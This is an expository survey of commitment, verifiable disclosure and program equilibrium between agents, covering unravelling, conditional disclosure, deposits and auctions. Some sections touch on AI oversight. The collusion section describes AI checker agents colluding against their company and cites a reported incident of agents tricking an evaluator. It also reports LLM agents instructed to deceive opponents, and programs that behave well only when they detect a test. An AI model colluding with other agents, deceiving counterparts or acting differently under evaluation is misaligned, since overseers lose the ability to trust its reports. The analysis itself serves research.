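The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the test to maximize convictions. She also correctly believes that a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Because she has no false beliefs, this isn't deception as defined here. But she reaches the right verdict no more often than if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone.

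A checkable commitment to a disclosure policy can therefore reduce what the other side learns. The commitment gives the judge more information than cheap talk would, although it doesn't improve her verdicts in this example. But she reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than she would if the prosecutor could prove guilt and had made no commitment.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point to rules that already provide such commitments. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Agents could make the same kind of commitment using cryptography or attested hardware. A program could hold the evidence, use a coin toss that neither side controls to decide which innocent defendants to flag, and prove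 that each report follows the announced rule. The judge would have to know the rule, or at least have proof that it flags no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants.

The judge could also commit in advance to convict only on proof of guilt. The prosecutor would then do best to provide that proof, and every verdict would be right. Rejecting the original test would not add to the judge's mistakes, because acquitting the flagged defendants produces as many mistakes as convicting them. If the prosecutor flagged slightly fewer innocent people, rejecting the test would lead to more mistakes than accepting it. As in the batch game, the outcome depends heavily on who commits first.

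### Why silence becomes bad news

When people can prove facts but can't commit to a disclosure policy, hiding information can become self-defeating. Economists call this *unravelling*. It is easiest to see when the judge can choose from many responses. Suppose the strength of the prosecutor's evidence is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and she sets bail at $1,000 per point. He wants high bail and can prove how strong his evidence is.

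1. If he always stayed silent, the judge would assume the average strength, 2, and set bail at $2,000. He therefore gains by proving a strength of 3 or 4.
2. Silence now means 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so he also proves a 2.
3. Silence now means 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, so he proves a 1.
4. Only a prosecutor with no evidence of any strength stays silent, and the judge sets bail at zero.

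Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", making the least favourable assumption consistent with what he has heard. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

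### When hiding still works

Milgrom assumed that the buyer could check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". Without that check, the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or has nothing to show. Suppose that half the time the prosecutor has nothing he can show, and that these cases have an average strength of 2, like the rest. A prosecutor who could prove a strength of 0 or 1 can now pretend to have nothing to show.

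Out of 100 cases, 50 have no provable evidence and an average strength of 2, 10 have a provable 0, and 10 have a provable 1. If the prosecutor stays silent in all 70 of these, their average strength is (50 × 2 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 1)/70, or about 1.57, so the judge sets bail at about $1,570. A prosecutor with a 1 does better by staying silent, and one with a 2 does better by proving it, so the unravelling stops there. Bail is right on average across the silent cases, but it is too high when the prosecutor is hiding weak evidence and too low, on average, when he has nothing he can prove.

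A log like the independent laboratory's can remove this doubt, because the buyer or judge can then treat a missing report as bad news.

Unravelling can also stop because the receiver has too few choices. In the bail example, slightly better evidence always brings slightly higher bail, but a verdict allows fewer outcomes, so a prosecutor whose statement already secures a conviction gains nothing by proving more.

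Suppose all 30 guilty defendants were near the scene of the crime, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The prosecutor proves only that a defendant was there. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor can't make the same claim about the other 40, because it would be false. He gets as many convictions as he did with the committed test, but without commitment. Titova and Zhang prove that with two possible actions and sufficiently varied facts, a sender can achieve the same result as with commitment, or come as close to it as he likes.

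The judge could instead expect proof of guilt and treat proof of presence alone as a sign of innocence. The prosecutor would then prove guilt whenever he could, and she would convict only the guilty. Both outcomes are equilibria. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies similar games with a limited number of actions and finds equilibria ranging from full disclosure to the one that suits the sender best.

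Zero-knowledge proofs make it easier to prove one true statement while withholding other relevant information, so the party relying on the proof should choose which statement is to be proved. For example, a judge who asks for proof of guilt is better protected than one who accepts whatever true statement the prosecutor offers.

A third limit is the receiver's attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a judge with time for only three of ten exhibits would see the three that most favour the side presenting them. She could still infer that none of the other seven was stronger than the weakest she saw.

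People may also be too trusting. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) cites an experiment in which receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so senders revealed less than the theory predicts. It also cites studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unravelling failed outside the laboratory.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested whether commitment has opposite effects depending on whether people can check messages. Their game closely resembles the prosecutor's. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Red therefore corresponds to guilt, which has a starting probability of one third.

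Each round had three stages:

1. The sender chose a public plan, setting how often each colour of ball would produce the message "red", "blue" or a blank.
2. The sender saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan.
3. The receiver saw the public plan and a message, then guessed. The message came from the public plan with a known probability and otherwise from the secret revision.

That probability was the sender's degree of commitment, which the researchers set at 20%, 80% or 100%. At 100% there was no revision stage. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message. In the others, messages were verifiable, so the sender could leave a message blank but couldn't misstate the ball's color. The researchers recruited 384 New York University students, who each took part in one of the six treatments. They played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis covers the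 last ten.

The researchers measured how informative the messages were by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the messages always revealed the colour, and 0 means they were useless.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
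| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, more commitment made senders less informative when messages were verifiable and more informative when they weren't. The 80% treatments show the same contrast within a single round. With unverifiable messages, the correlation fell from 0.43 for the public plans to 0.02 for the secret revisions, because senders who had promised to report blue balls honestly then called them red. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders who had planned to leave some red balls unreported proved they were red after seeing them.

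The sizes of the effects matched the theory less well. With full commitment, the predicted correlation was 0.50 for both kinds of message, but the observed correlation was 0.77 for verifiable messages and 0.34 for unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders acted as if they couldn't commit, so they revealed everything when messages were verifiable and said nothing useful when they weren't.

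Verifiable messages protected the receivers even when the theory predicted no benefit, partly because the senders failed to exploit their commitment. A program that calculates the best disclosure policy might not make the same mistake, so it would be risky to count on the same protection in dealings between agents.

### Hidden tests

A prosecutor who has committed to one test may still run others in secret and report only the helpful results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to a first test, reports its result, and can then run more tests privately. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run.

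In the original courtroom example, hidden tests can't help the prosecutor because the judge already convicts everyone the first test flags and knows that everyone else is innocent. But suppose the judge can also convict on a lesser charge, which she does when the chance of guilt is between one third and two thirds. The prosecutor values a lesser conviction at 2 points and a full one at 3, as in the paper's example.

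His best test now flags all 30 guilty defendants and 60 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability one third, so the judge convicts all 90 on the lesser charge, for a score of 180. If he then secretly ran a second, perfectly accurate test and revealed only proofs of guilt, a trusting judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants on the full charge and the other 60 still on the lesser one. His score would rise to 210.

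A judge who expected this would become suspicious whenever a flagged defendant had no second result. If she were certain he had run the second test, she would acquit all 60 innocent defendants, and he would score only 90. His ability to cheat therefore undermines his original commitment, even if he would prefer to give up that ability. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei prove that in cases like this, the sender can't get the full value of commitment in any equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run.

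If the judge knows the limit on tests, a prosecutor can prove that he isn't hiding results by using up the tests he has left. For example, if he can run at most two more, he can run two that reveal nothing, such as coin tosses, and report both.

That won't work for an agent that can run an unknown number of simulations overnight. The other side would need a log that records each test before the result is known, and a reason to believe that nobody can run unlogged tests. Legal duties to report results are often not met. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to a US government agency; 40.9% of the trials met the one-year deadline.

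### When an informed AI can't stay silent

Unravelling helps a judge who wants the truth, but it also helps an attacker looking for a weak target. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI that tries to help a defender but whose advice an attacker can also read. Its main result is that, in a broad class of conflicts, public advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find its own. The paper also gives examples in which the AI's presence makes the defender worse off.

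In one of them, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how to attack without knowing which. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it makes a minor attack. The defender then gets 2 either way.

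If an AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly, it does so when the defender is strong. The attacker then stays away, and the defender gets 3. But when the AI offers no proof, the attacker knows the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. Adding the AI lowers the defender's average from 2 to −3.5 and raises the attacker's from 1.5 to 2.5.

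The AI makes the best choice available in each case, but its presence does damage because the attacker knows it would speak up for a strong defender. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the result would be the same as if it weren't there. A promise of silence isn't enough, because the AI would have an incentive to break it once it saw a strong defender.

Private advice can backfire too. In a second example, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. A wrong guess would lose so many points that an uninformed defender declines. The attacker's best response to this does the defender little harm, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the state, guessing correctly always earns one point more than declining. The attacker knows this and switches to another action, which leaves the defender with 2.

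These small games were built to prove that such harm is possible, so they don't indicate how common it is. But the first result doesn't require a separate AI adviser, since a defender that knew its own strength and could prove it would face the same problem. Giving an agent an easy way to prove a fact can leave it unable to keep that fact private without arousing suspicion. An agent that needs to stay silent would have to show that it can't produce the proof, like a voter in Schelling's secret ballot example, who can't prove how they voted.

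### True promises that steer a cautious player

A player can also exploit another's scepticism about silence. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) consider a cautious player, A, who judges each option by the worst result it might bring. The other player, B, must tell the truth about its future moves and keep to what it reveals, but it can choose which moves to reveal.

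In the simplest example, A goes left or right, and B then picks between two endings. Going left gives A 0 or 2, and going right gives A 1 or 3. A goes right because its worst result there is 1 rather than 0. B then picks the ending it prefers, which gives A 3 and B 2.

Suppose B instead truthfully reveals that it would choose the ending worth 2 to A if A went left. The worst result on the left is now 2, which beats the worst result on the right, so A goes left. A gets 2 and B gets 3. The disclosure raises the payoff A can be sure of from 1 to 2, but lowers the payoff A actually receives from 3 to 2.

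This takes few disclosures even in long games. If each player makes n moves with two options each time, the game has 2^(2n) possible endings. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that B needs to reveal at most n moves to reach any ending it can bring about in this way. With ten moves each, at most ten disclosures are enough in a game with about a million endings. B cannot reach every ending, however. In one of their examples with 16 endings, B can steer A to only four.

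B could seal each revealed move in advance and later prove that it had kept to that move, and A would find nothing wrong. A's mistake is to assume the worst about the moves B hasn't revealed. That assumption protected Milgrom's buyer because the salesman always wanted the product to look better, so he had no reason to hide good news. B does have a reason to hide good news, since it wants to keep A away from the right-hand side.

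A could avoid the trap by working out what B would want to do on the right. It would then expect 3 there and ignore the offer on the left. If A doesn't know B's preferences, it could refuse to act until B also reveals its move on the right. In a long game, A would need to see B's whole policy, because B could otherwise leave out the move that mattered.

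## Policies that depend on the other agent's policy

An agent that can see the other agent's whole policy can make its own policy depend on that policy. Two agents can then promise "I will if you will" without either having to go first.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Both would rather both share than both refuse, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Sharing counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. The table uses common payoffs for this game, with A's first.

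| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Committing first helped the leader in the batch game, but it doesn't help here. If A binds itself to cooperate, B defects and gets 5.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

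Now suppose each programmer submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing. Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both programmers submit this program, both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. The program avoids an endless loop because it compares two texts and doesn't need to predict what the other program will do.

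The arrangement is brittle because both programs defect if their texts differ at all, even by a space or a variable name. Two companies that had the same idea separately would almost certainly write it differently, so their programs would defect against each other. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### What conditional commitments make possible

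The same method works in other games. Let *v*ᵢ be the lowest payoff that the other players can hold player *i* to:

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *u*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, *v*ᵢ is 1. Tennenholtz proved that payoffs *x* can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some strategies produce them and *x*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ for every player. Each program plays its part of an agreed outcome if all the texts match. If one text differs, the other programs punish its owner.

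Game theorists call a result of this type a *folk theorem*. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves one for two players who may use any kind of conditional commitment or decline to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) expresses such a commitment as a function, *C*ʲ → *A*ⁱ, that takes the other player's commitment as input and returns one's own action.

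Each agent's commitment depends on the other's commitment, not directly on the other's action, because conditions on actions can conflict or leave the outcome undetermined. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If the first will go exactly when the second goes, and the second will go exactly when the first stays home, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. If each will go exactly when the other does, the rules allow both to go or both to stay home. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment respond to which commitment the other agent chose, so any pair of commitments determines a pair of actions.

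Folk theorems identify which outcomes are possible but don't predict which one the players will reach. In the batch game, the follower can limit the leader's payoff to 4, and the leader can limit the follower's to 2. Conditional commitments can therefore support payoffs of 4 and 4, 5 and 2, or 6 and 3, with the leader's payoff first. The last pair is the outcome the leader got by extortion. If the two agents' programs are designed for different outcomes, they may punish each other.

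Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working-paper version of the article by Kalai and colleagues, mentions sellers who all promise to match their competitors' prices. These promises can keep prices for buyers as high as a monopolist would set them.

### Checking behaviour instead of text

A program can avoid the brittleness of copy-checking by looking at what the other program does. FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

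Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code looks different, although each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, both programs would find a proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

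*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. One program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it. Another cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Each program is the other with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and swapping the words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. When the two play each other, they must therefore take opposite actions. Since the first cannot be exploited, it defects and the more trusting program cooperates.

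*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. Each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends because it can stop at every level. Always defecting against this program earns 1 + 4ε on average with the payoffs above, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

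Simulation is less powerful than copy-checking in theory. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that even with two players, Oesterheld's approach can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never finish.

### Disclosing a secret only to a safe program

These results assume that the players know all the relevant facts. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) allows private information but gives players no way to prove it. The achievable payoffs must then also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by misreporting private information.

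DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove this restriction. In their model, each agent submits a device that makes two decisions after examining the other devices: whether to disclose its owner's private fact, and what action to take. With two agents, the equilibrium devices follow these rules:

- *Disclosure*: reveal the fact if the other device is the expected one, and otherwise reveal nothing.
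- *Action*: play the agreed part, which can depend on both facts, if the other device is the expected one. Otherwise, punish the other agent.

The folk theorem says that these devices can support any payoffs that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that some joint plan produces them. They must also be *interim individually rational*. This means that an agent that knows its own fact *t*, but not the other's, expects at least as much from the deal as from its best response to punishment:

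*x*(*t*) ≥ max over actions *a* of E[*u*(*a*, punishment) | *t*].

This must hold for every fact the agent might have. Conversely, every equilibrium meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that agents can't disclose a false fact and that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers.

A device has to check its counterpart before disclosing anything, because punishment may work only if the punished agent remains uncertain about the punisher's secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast this with an earlier design in which devices disclosed unconditionally, which left the punisher open to exploitation.

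### A war that conditional disclosure prevents

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in symbols. With numbers added, suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20, as in Fearon's example. Country 2 would win with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Country 1 believes there is a 25% chance that the army is strong, and makes a single offer.

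War is worth $50 to a strong country 2 and $10 to a weak one. If country 1 offers $10, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 then keeps $90 three times in four and gets $10 from war otherwise, for an average of $70. Offering $50 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with only $50, so it offers $10 and risks war.

Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is vulnerable. If country 1 attacked the vulnerable site, it would gain $10 and country 2 would lose $15. Attacking the other site would cost country 1 $12, so it won't guess. After an inspection, country 1 would offer a strong country 2 $50 and then attack the vulnerable site. That would leave country 2 with $35, so it does better to refuse the inspection and fight.

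Now suppose country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer $55 to a strong country and $15 to a weak one, and to attack neither site.

| | Country 1, on average | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | $70 | $50 | $10 |
| Only a strong country discloses, unconditionally | $82.50 | $35 | $10 |
| Conditional disclosure | $75 | $55 | $15 |

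Conditional disclosure prevents the war and leaves everyone better off than no disclosure. Commitment alone would not be enough, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get the $55.

The example depends on the inspectors learning both facts together. As DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, if country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the site, it would do so whenever it was strong, so staying silent would reveal that it was weak. A zero-knowledge proof could make this possible if both sides trusted the data about the army.

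Separating facts doesn't always remove the need for conditional disclosure. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize and both must pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is a random number between 0 and 1 that only it knows. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with value *s* bids *s*²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins 80% of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the higher value will bid a token amount and the other will bid nothing. This raises the expected profit of a firm with a value of 0.8 to almost 0.64. Most of this gain comes at the expense of whoever collects the bids.

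### Turning the device into a program

The devices in the theorem recognize only one another, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's program to private information. With two agents, the extended program works roughly as follows.

1. The program simulates the other program to find out whether it would disclose its fact. If not, it punishes.
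2. If the other program would disclose, it simulates the other program's action. It plays its own part of the deal only if the other program would do the same.
3. It discloses its own fact only if the other program would disclose and act as the deal requires.
4. At each level of simulation, there is a probability ε that it skips the checks and goes ahead with the deal.

The programs use shared random numbers, so copies of the program skip the checks at the same level. They can't detect which level they are on. A program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real interaction.

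Skipping checks lets a cheat gain something, but DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the gain is at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *u* is $100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about $2. The program may also occasionally disclose its fact to a cheat or punish a program that would have cooperated.

### What the agents have to verify

In the war example, country 2 must be able to check that the program it examined is the one that will act for country 1. It must also know that this program will make the promised offer and won't attack. Country 1 needs to know that the inspection results are true. If both sides have secrets, the one that receives the other's secret first might try to quit, as Alice could in Blum's coin toss. The commitment must therefore cover both the disclosure and what the agents do afterward.

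Showing the other side a program's full source code may reveal the fact that the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices had decided. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other side's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. A trusted execution environment could serve as the box, but an owner with physical access might be able to break into it.

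Reading the code helps even less if the agent is a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that another agent can't interpret a network's weights and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. Formal proofs don't solve this in general, because no procedure can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will do.

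An agent might instead keep its policy hidden and prove only selected properties of it. In the war example, country 1 would need to prove only what it will offer and that it won't attack.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues helps identify which properties are enough. They say an agent has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other agent but takes any action the first agent wants. If both agents can do this and neither randomizes, program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, even one such agent rules out cooperation in these equilibria, because it does better by switching to a program that defects.

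Proof that a reputable company wrote the program doesn't by itself show that the program will cooperate, since the company could also have written one that defects. Passing a thousand tests isn't enough either if the program can distinguish a test from the real interaction. The proof has to show that the program is constrained in the action that matters, for example that it will cooperate with this particular counterpart.

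An agent that proves only selected properties can prove everything the other side asks for and still use a trick that nobody had thought of, like the seller that sealed the highest possible price. Agents also have to agree on a format for their conditions, or each may wait for a proof that the other can't produce. Proving how a large language model will respond to every possible message is infeasible, so a small program around the model would have to enforce the promised behaviour.

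### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could use readable programs in this way. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the programs' names and comments, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

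Newer models would probably score higher, but the programs came from a public research library, so they weren't written to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and wrote new programs, over ten generations. The researchers used three types of agent and ran each pairing ten times. One type maximized its score, another did so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third had instructions to deceive when that would help.

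The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which they move around a grid collecting coins. A player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. GPT-4o then judged whether each program tried to exploit its opponent, defend against it, copy it or mislead it.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones that often wrote feints, programs that seem designed mainly to mislead. Yet they didn't score much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. The judge could read each agent's description of its own strategy, but the opponent never saw it, so a feint that was obvious to the judge might still have fooled the opponent.

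One deceptive agent's Coin Game program listed its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. This is ordinary planning, which an opponent could have seen by reading the code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to model a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

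The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules based on past moves, similar to "tit for tat", which repeats the opponent's last move. The results therefore show more about how agents adapt over repeated games than about whether reading code can secure cooperation in a single encounter.

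Lin and colleagues have a language model rewrite one agent's program to do better against another's, using the scores and software tests as feedback. They report that this worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative game on a grid. Agents in such games gain by working together, so these results provide little evidence about whether an agent could spot a deceptive program.

### When cooperation is collusion

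Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work. Each would gain by reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better if both stay silent than if both report. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the company. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

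The researchers studied how much agents need to know about one another to collude, using eight simple programs, mostly from earlier research. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. They measured *transparency* as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure it faced a program it would choose to cooperate with.

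At that level, with signals based on the programs' behaviour, cooperation appeared suddenly. Both players defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and those that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the other program exactly.

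The work did not involve language models. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

Two negotiating agents may want to show each other enough to make a deal possible, while a company that uses agents to check one another would want to limit what they can learn about each other. Hiding the agents' source code may not prevent cooperation, because signals based on behaviour can also lead to it. With a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation appeared once behavioural signals had removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, compared with 7% for signals based on similarities in the code.

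## Making a broken commitment costly

Cryptography can expose a broken commitment, but it can't punish the agent that broke it or force an agent to open a sealed value. One remedy is a deposit that someone holds and returns only if the agent keeps its commitment. This works like the leader's forfeit in the batch game.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose a selling agent gains G by breaking a commitment and keeps this gain even if the buyer finds out. The buyer can prove the breach with probability q, and the seller then loses a deposit D. A breach costs the seller qD on average, so the deposit deters it if

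D > G/q.

If the seller gains 100 euros from a breach and the buyer can prove half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 200 euros. If the enforcer can also make the seller give back the gain, the seller profits only from unproven breaches. The condition becomes D > G(1 − q)/q, so any deposit above 100 euros is enough.

Enforcers can also take an honest seller's deposit by mistake. If this happens with probability w, the original condition becomes D > G/(q − w). With w at 2%, the deposit must exceed about 208 euros, and these mistakes cost an honest seller about 4 euros per deal on average.

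The same money can't safely back several deals at once. A seller that used one 200-euro deposit for ten deals could break all ten commitments, gain 1,000 euros and lose at most 200.

### An auctioneer with fake bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 100 and 60, the winner pays 60. But an auctioneer who sees both bids can invent a third bid of 99 and charge 99, and the winner can't tell that the bid was fake.

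Hash commitments make this harder, because the auctioneer has to seal any fake bids before learning the real ones. But it can seal several, say 90, 110 and 130. Once the real bidders open their bids, the auctioneer opens only the 90 and claims that the bidders who sealed the 110 and 130 have dropped out. The winner pays 90 instead of 60.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) explains why the auction can't stop when a bid stays sealed. Anyone could then block a sale by sealing a bid and never opening it. Restarting would be worse, because the auctioneer would already know the honest bids.

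Their solution is to fine every bidder who leaves a bid unopened and give the money to the winner. If the auctioneer received the fines, it would lose nothing by fining its own fake bidders. A fake bidder won't pay a fine afterwards, so in practice each bidder would have to deposit the money in advance. With a fine of 50 per bid, hiding the bids of 110 and 130 would cost the auctioneer 100 and gain it only 30.

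The auctioneer could instead seal only the 90 and hope for a higher real bid. If the highest real bid were 80, the auctioneer would have to open the 90 and lose the sale, or hide it and pay the fine. A fake bid that the auctioneer has to open works like a minimum price. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction already uses the minimum price that earns the most on average, so the auctioneer can't expect to gain by adding another.

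The fine has to be large enough to outweigh the possible gain from hiding bids, which depends on how likely very high values are.

| Distribution of bidders' values | Fine that prevents cheating |
|---|---|
| No value exceeds a known maximum | Anything above that maximum |
| Monotone hazard rate | The best minimum price, however many bidders there are |
| Strongly regular, with a heavier tail | A fine that grows with the number of bidders and may leave a small gain from cheating |
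| Equal revenue: the chance of a value above x is 1/x | None |

The *hazard rate* measures how likely a value is to be just above x, given that it is at least x. If this rate never falls as x rises, very high values are rare. In one such distribution, the chance of a value above x is e^(−x/50), and the average value is 50. The best minimum price is then 50, so the fine of 50 in the example is enough.

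The last row describes a market where extreme values are much more common. Any minimum price of 1 or more earns the seller 1 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. Suppose there is one real bidder, and the seller seals ten fake bids. The lowest is 100 times the fine, and each of the others is 100 times the one below it. The seller opens the fakes below the real bid and hides the rest. If the real bid is below all of them, the seller opens them all and makes no sale. The seller pays at most 0.1 in fines on average, because the real bid is rarely high enough to trigger them, and its average profit is at least 9.8. Raising the fine doesn't prevent this, because the seller can raise its fake bids in proportion.

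The formula G/q has the same weakness because it requires a limit on G. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that monitoring and penalties work poorly when a rare breach can bring an enormous gain. They cite a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting lopsided payoffs.

### What an enforcer has to observe

In *escrow*, a third party holds money until someone confirms that the agents have met the agreed conditions. This works well for fees. But the risk of losing a 50-euro fee won't deter an agent that handles 1,000 euros of a client's money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) therefore proposes that the provider also post collateral before receiving the client's money, and that clients be able to buy insurance.

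A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It suits the auction because it can collect the commitments and deposits, check each opening, and pay the fines once the deadline passes. As Allen and colleagues note, blockchains don't keep data secret by themselves, so the bidders still have to seal their bids.

Many agreements depend on events that a smart contract can't observe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract about a building's condition, which would need a reliable oracle. The paper also points out that an owner may get around a commitment built into an agent by shutting the agent down. A deposit held outside the agent avoids this problem.

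The people who run an enforcement system can cheat too. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who add transactions to a blockchain can see others' pending transactions and insert their own first.

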